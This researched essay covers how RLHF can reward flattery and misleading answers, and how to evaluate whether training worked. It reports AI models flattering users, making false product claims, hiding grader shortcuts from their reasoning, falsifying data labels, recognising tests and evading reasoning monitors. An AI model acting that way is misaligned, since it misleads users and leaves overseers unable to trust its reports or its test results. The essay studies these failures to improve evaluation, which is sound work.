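In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

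The effect of changing the weights is easy to see with made-up scores. Suppose a user plans to quit a steady job tomorrow to sell novelty socks:

| Answer | Primary reward | Users' ratings | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 70% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brilliant, hand in your notice!" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Explains the risks and asks about savings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

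The flattering answer takes the lead once the ratings have more than 60% of the weight. OpenAI didn't publish its real weights.

OpenAI tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged.

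OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to testers' judgement. It also planned an optional early trial for users and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight in its feedback.

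This is the clearest public case of feedback from deployment making a model worse, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and never reported the effect of removing only the ratings. The flattery was also blatant enough for people to notice within days. They might have taken longer to notice a policy that had learnt to state wrong facts more convincingly.

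### Penalties that hide the fault

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent harmful behaviour by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, the policy stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in existing safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop harmful advice in the therapy setting but improved benchmark scores, so developers relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

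*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related accident at Google. One training run mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to satisfy the grader without properly doing the task, to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

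The 61% drop exaggerates even the apparent improvement. If shortcuts became 26% more common, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to about 80, while the number it used without mentioning would have risen from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and gave this run as an example of why.

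The same could happen with flattery. If labellers give low ratings to compliments like "What a brilliant question!", the policy may drop the compliments but still endorse the user's mistakes.

### More time, better tools and AI critics

Better judgement would help a great deal if developers could get it. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness, the policies became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Sharma and colleagues got a similar result without training the policy. They told a model to be sycophantic about misconceptions and sampled 4,096 answers to each. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers that Claude 2's reward model picked as best were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

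Giving labellers more time may not be enough. For the reading task, one of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on judgements of arguments that people made without a time limit. The policy trained against it still became more misleading, by about as much as the policy trained against the reward model based on Chatbot Arena data. The reward model may not have captured everything those judges knew.

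Tools look more promising for programming. The students wrote only a few simple tests each, while the full set averaged 34 per problem, so a tool that wrote harder tests would make their approval more accurate. Checking claims against documents does the same for factual answers and has already reduced hallucinations in small models.

Another idea is to have an AI critic point out errors to the evaluator, or to have two models argue opposite sides. Wen and colleagues list several such methods but note that researchers had rarely tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that catches only clumsy mistakes would leave the convincing ones in place. Wen and colleagues also trained a detector on a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their RLHF model.

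Sharma and colleagues tried a much simpler change that required no new labels. They added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored. Choosing answers by these scores consistently produced less sycophancy than using the ordinary reward model, though still much more than using the ideal judge. This suggests that the reward model could distinguish truthful answers from flattering ones better than its usual scores implied.

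### Feedback after the consequences

People can often judge advice better once they've acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback given either straight after the conversation or after a simulated purchase. The assistant could see what each product offered, but the customer had to ask. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £1,000 when £800 would have done scored 0.8.

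Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the shop has none. An assistant that claims a 4K set is 8K may get a good rating immediately, but the purchase has a true value of −1 to the customer. Llama-2-7B learnt to make such false claims when it was trained on immediate feedback from simulated customers. Their satisfaction kept rising during training, while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. When the customers saw the outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction and true value both rose, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions was 8K.

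A language model predicts the outcomes and may do so badly. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the prediction doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assistant therefore gains nothing by making the customer more optimistic. Most of the training used simulated people, but the researchers also report better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with human participants. The method also improved results on TruthfulQA, although the training covered only shopping.

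Hindsight works well for a television because the buyer soon finds out what it can do. It would help little with the claim about church windows, which a user could believe for life without consequences. Waiting for long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposed, has the same weakness, because someone can stay pleased with a wrong answer for years.

### Penalising agreement itself

Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction. They derive the policy that is closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce while being no more sycophantic than the starting model. Developers can train towards it by subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the church-window example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the advantage of agreeing, and the policy stays at 20% however weak the KL penalty is.

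That only stops sycophancy from growing, so the 20% remains. The penalty must also apply only to agreement with false beliefs, or the policy will learn to contradict users who are right. This requires detecting both the agreement and the falsehood, which is easy for a list of known misconceptions but again requires a reliable fact-checker for new claims. A detector that recognises only open agreement could also teach the policy to agree less openly.

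### Whether the limits are inherent

Casper and colleagues argued in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that better methods can solve some of RLHF's problems, but others need something besides RLHF. They say the second group includes people's difficulty in judging hard tasks and a model's ability to mislead the people judging it.

Others are more hopeful. Liang and colleagues keep human judgement but change when people give it. Shapira and colleagues treat the bias as something developers can measure and subtract. Yang and colleagues blame developers' choices of training data more than human preferences. If they are right, developers could fix much of the problem themselves. They recommend curating data at every stage rather than correcting only the preference stage, because most of the sycophancy is already present by then.

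The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Nearly all the remedies that worked gave the judge information the original labeller lacked, such as a full set of tests or the outcome of a purchase. Casper and colleagues could reasonably call that going beyond ordinary RLHF. Their pessimism is hardest to answer where no such information exists yet, as with a forecast for 2050 or a new scientific theory that only a handful of people can follow, because a fluent wrong answer can then win every comparison.

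## Checking whether a training run worked

Suppose a developer reports that online RLHF cut a model's hallucination rate from 40% to 20%. Even if both numbers are correct, another part of the process could have caused the drop, or the model might just be answering fewer questions. A careful developer already has the figures needed for most of the checks that distinguish these cases.

### Baselines

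The effect of reinforcement learning should be measured against the supervised model, not the raw pretrained one. For example, InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 but more often than the supervised models.

A claim about online training also needs an offline run with the same starting model, data and scorer. Chen, Asai and colleagues included such a run, and kept the two answers in each DPO pair within 10% of each other in length so that DPO couldn't gain by favoring a certain length. For a claim about fresh human labels, the fair comparison is a run with the same number of labels on older answers, as in Anthropic's experiment with 44,000 comparisons.

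The rates before and after training must come from the same test, and it is easy to mix up results from different tests. The introduction to Chen, Asai and colleagues' paper reports that the hallucination rate in long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, while the main results show a fall from 61.9% to 37.5%. Both are relative reductions of about 40%. Combining the starting rate from the introduction with the final rate from the main results would give 51%.

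The way developers build a test can also favour the newer model. GPT-6 Astra refused far more jailbreak requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to break its earlier models. OpenAI says it therefore expected the older models to score badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply been trained to refuse them. The test was still biased against Sol, and the gap would probably be smaller on attacks aimed equally at both models.

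### A judge from outside the training run

The training reward can't also be the test of whether a run worked, because the policy was trained to raise it. In *Llama 2*, for example, the chat model's lead over ChatGPT shrank when GPT-4 replaced Meta's own reward models as the judge.

Meta reported a win rate of more than 60% with GPT-4 as the judge, leaving out ties. The human ratings for helpfulness had 36% wins, 31.5% ties and 32.5% losses, so leaving out ties gives a win rate of only 53%, or 36/(36 + 32.5). The two tests used different prompts, so the difference may not come entirely from the choice of judge.

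Human raters can also be biased. Meta warned that its safety raters followed content standards that probably favoured its own models. OpenAI's test of safe completions was less prone to this bias because the outside reviewers hadn't seen the company's rules.

For hallucinations, the final check should use a different model from the one in the reward, and preferably a different method. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with a reward from Qwen3-32B that penalised only contradictions. For the final test, GPT-4.1 split each long answer into claims, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini checked whether the evidence supported each one. This test counts unsupported claims as wrong, so a policy that had learnt only to make claims that nothing contradicts would have done badly.

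### Measures that belong together

Any single rate of bad answers can fall for an uninteresting reason. Here are three made-up models answering the same 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Error rate, all questions | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 400 | 100 | 40% | 56% |
| After training, version A | 250 | 200 | 550 | 20% | 56% |
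| After training, version B | 480 | 200 | 320 | 20% | 71% |

Both versions halve the error rate, so the error rate alone can't distinguish them. Version A does it by declining half the questions it used to answer, apparently at random, and loses half its right answers as well. Version B has learnt something about which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

For long answers, the equivalent figures are length and the number of correct facts. OpenAI tests factuality on conversations that users had flagged for errors, and one of its measures is whether an answer contains any error at all. That measure depends heavily on length. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, cutting answers from 30 claims to 13 would lower the share of answers with an error from 45% to 23%, even though each claim was no more likely to be correct.

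Length can distort scores in the other direction too, because a long answer has more chances to satisfy a rubric. On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 with answers averaging 2,313 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers, which puts Sol ahead by 57.0 to 56.5. GPT-5.5 would still score higher if the rate were below about 2.55 points, so the ranking depends on the rate OpenAI chose. OpenAI also publishes the raw scores and lengths, so readers can check this.

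For harmful responses, developers should also measure the false-refusal rate, preferably on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Training has most clearly worked if both rates fall. If one falls and the other rises, the developer has chosen a different balance between them, which may be right for the product but is not an improvement on both.

### How many answers a test needs

If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that gives 10 million answers a day would produce about 10,000 harmful ones, if its users' prompts were like those in the test.

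Comparing two models takes more answers than people tend to expect. The number needed from each model is roughly

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Rates to tell apart | Answers needed from each model |
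|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,700 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |

By the same formula, a test with 96 questions, such as MMHal-Bench, can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more when the rates are near 50%. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed.

Rare faults are easy to miss. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, caught the model falsifying data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no cases.

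Counting claims instead of answers can make a sample look larger than it is. A model that confuses two scientists with the same name will get a whole biography wrong, so the 30 claims in it aren't 30 independent pieces of evidence. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same answer, 9,000 claims from 300 answers carry about as much information as 2,300 independent ones.

The choice of questions can affect a benchmark score more than the choice of model. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) tested 58 models on a benchmark that labels both hallucination and imagination. Differences between test items accounted for 74.5% of the variance in scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.41%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the benchmark's reliability was 0.567 for ranking models and 0.248 for their absolute scores. Scores this unreliable are a poor basis for claiming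 that a model "hallucinates 12% of the time" or for comparing rates from different sets of questions. Other benchmarks may be more reliable, but developers seldom publish reliability figures.

These calculations don't account for random variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed can produce a noticeably different policy, and testing one policy on more answers won't measure that variation.

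### Errors by raters and fact-checkers

To rate helpfulness, Meta had three people judge each comparison independently and measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lowest when the models were closely matched, as with Llama 2 and ChatGPT, and highest when one was clearly better.

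Random mistakes by raters make the measured difference between two models smaller than the real one. If model A's answers are better on 60% of prompts and each rater picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, the measured win rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%.

Automatic fact-checkers need the same scrutiny, and fewer papers provide it. If t is the true share of false claims, s the share of false claims that the checker catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

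$$m = s\,t + f\,(1 - t)$$

The next table uses made-up values:

| | True rate, t | False claims caught, s | True claims flagged, f | Measured rate, m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 80% | 10% | 38% |
| After, with half as many false claims | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| After, with false claims that are harder to catch | 40% | 45% | 10% | 24% |

The last two rows have the same measured rate, but in the last row the policy is just as inaccurate as before. This is plausible, because Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made wrong answers harder for people to detect. If s and f are known, the true rate is (m − f)/(s − f), but a value of s measured on the old model's answers may not hold for the new model's. People therefore have to check a sample of claims from both models, including claims that the checker passed.

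False alarms also limit how low the measured rate can go. With these values for s and f, a model with no false claims would still have a measured rate of 10%, and reducing the true rate from 2% to 1% would lower the measured rate only from 11.4% to 10.7%.

### Lost skills and unfamiliar conditions

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested their policies on ten benchmarks for other abilities, including mathematics, coding and following instructions, and stopped training if any score fell by more than 10%. This is sensible, but because the benchmarks helped to choose the policy, they are no longer an independent test of it. The rule also would not catch the loss of a skill outside the ten, such as the rhyming that Llama 2 lost.

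Hallucination benchmarks measure different things. FActScore checks the separate facts in a long answer, while ALCE checks whether citations are correct and complete. Success on one test is weak evidence of success on another, as InstructGPT's mixed results showed. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that without sound reference answers nobody can tell legitimate creativity from hallucination. It also recommends checking a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, because an answer can look right even when the logic behind it is faulty.

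The test prompts should include some unlike those used in training. Meta's human evaluation of helpfulness included no coding or reasoning prompts, and raters judged only the last answer in each conversation. Meta tested in English, and about 90% of the pretraining data was also in English. A refusal learnt in English may not carry over to Welsh, and the model may not be equally accurate in both languages.

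Long conversations give a model more chances to fail. OpenAI now tests conversations about mental health and self-harm with simulated users, who respond to what the model says, and it grades every message instead of just the last. It reports the share of messages that are safe, which can understate how many conversations contain an unsafe one. If 99% of messages were safe and failures were independent, 26% of conversations with 30 replies would contain at least one unsafe reply. For hallucinations, *HalluHard* (2026) is a difficult multi-turn test, but its developers warn against relying too heavily on its scores and recommend using broader evaluations alongside it.

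Testers should also know which safeguards are on. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Every variant with full production safeguards refused requests for help evading biological screening. An early variant without the outer classifiers rarely refused them, which a test of only the complete product would not have shown.

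OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. All the variants shared the same checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards, so the refusals aren't evidence that further training worked.

### Models that recognise tests

All these checks assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use, which is getting harder to assume. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic didn't think this undermined its safety assessment, but called it an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour, and OpenAI says this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

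The rates have since risen. Apollo found written signs of test recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Because of this and its short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the card lists more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects future versions to always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. The published rates do not show recognition that frequent, but they count only what a model writes in its reasoning. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is also better than its predecessor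 at evading monitors that read that reasoning.

Tests understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it recognises them. If a model recognises half its tests and never misbehaves in those, a measured misbehaviour rate of 1% implies a rate of 2% when it doesn't suspect a test. If it recognises 90% of its tests, the same measurement implies a rate of 10%.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, where it sometimes attacked outside targets. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this affected its actions. A model that attacks only targets it correctly identifies as simulated is less worrying than one that would attack real ones.

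The best available way to deal with models recognising tests is to build the tests from real use. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and had each model write a new final turn. GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it showed signs of recognising the test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Openly stated recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but this check can't rule out recognition that neither model wrote down.

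Most of this evidence concerns agents and deception. Much less evidence addresses whether models become more truthful when they suspect a test. Researchers could easily check this by hiding factual questions in ordinary conversations and comparing the error rate with the error rate on a benchmark.

### A checklist

| What to ask for | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| Results for the supervised model and for an offline run on equal data | Crediting online RLHF with gains from demonstrations, extra data or a better scorer |
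| A judge that played no part in training | A policy that has learnt to please its own reward model |
| Harmful answers with false refusals; hallucinations with abstentions, length and correct facts | Safety or accuracy gained by answering less |
| Sample sizes and margins of error | Luck, and rare faults that a small test misses |
| Agreement among raters, and human checks of the fact-checker on old and new answers | Noisy labels, and errors that have become harder to detect |
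| Tests of other skills, languages and long conversations, with outer filters off as well as on | Lost abilities, narrow training and filters that hide a weak model |
| Replays of real use, and results with recognised tests left out | Good behaviour only under examination |
| A person who reads the answers and can delay the release | Faults nobody thought to measure, like the flattery that GPT-4o's testers half noticed |
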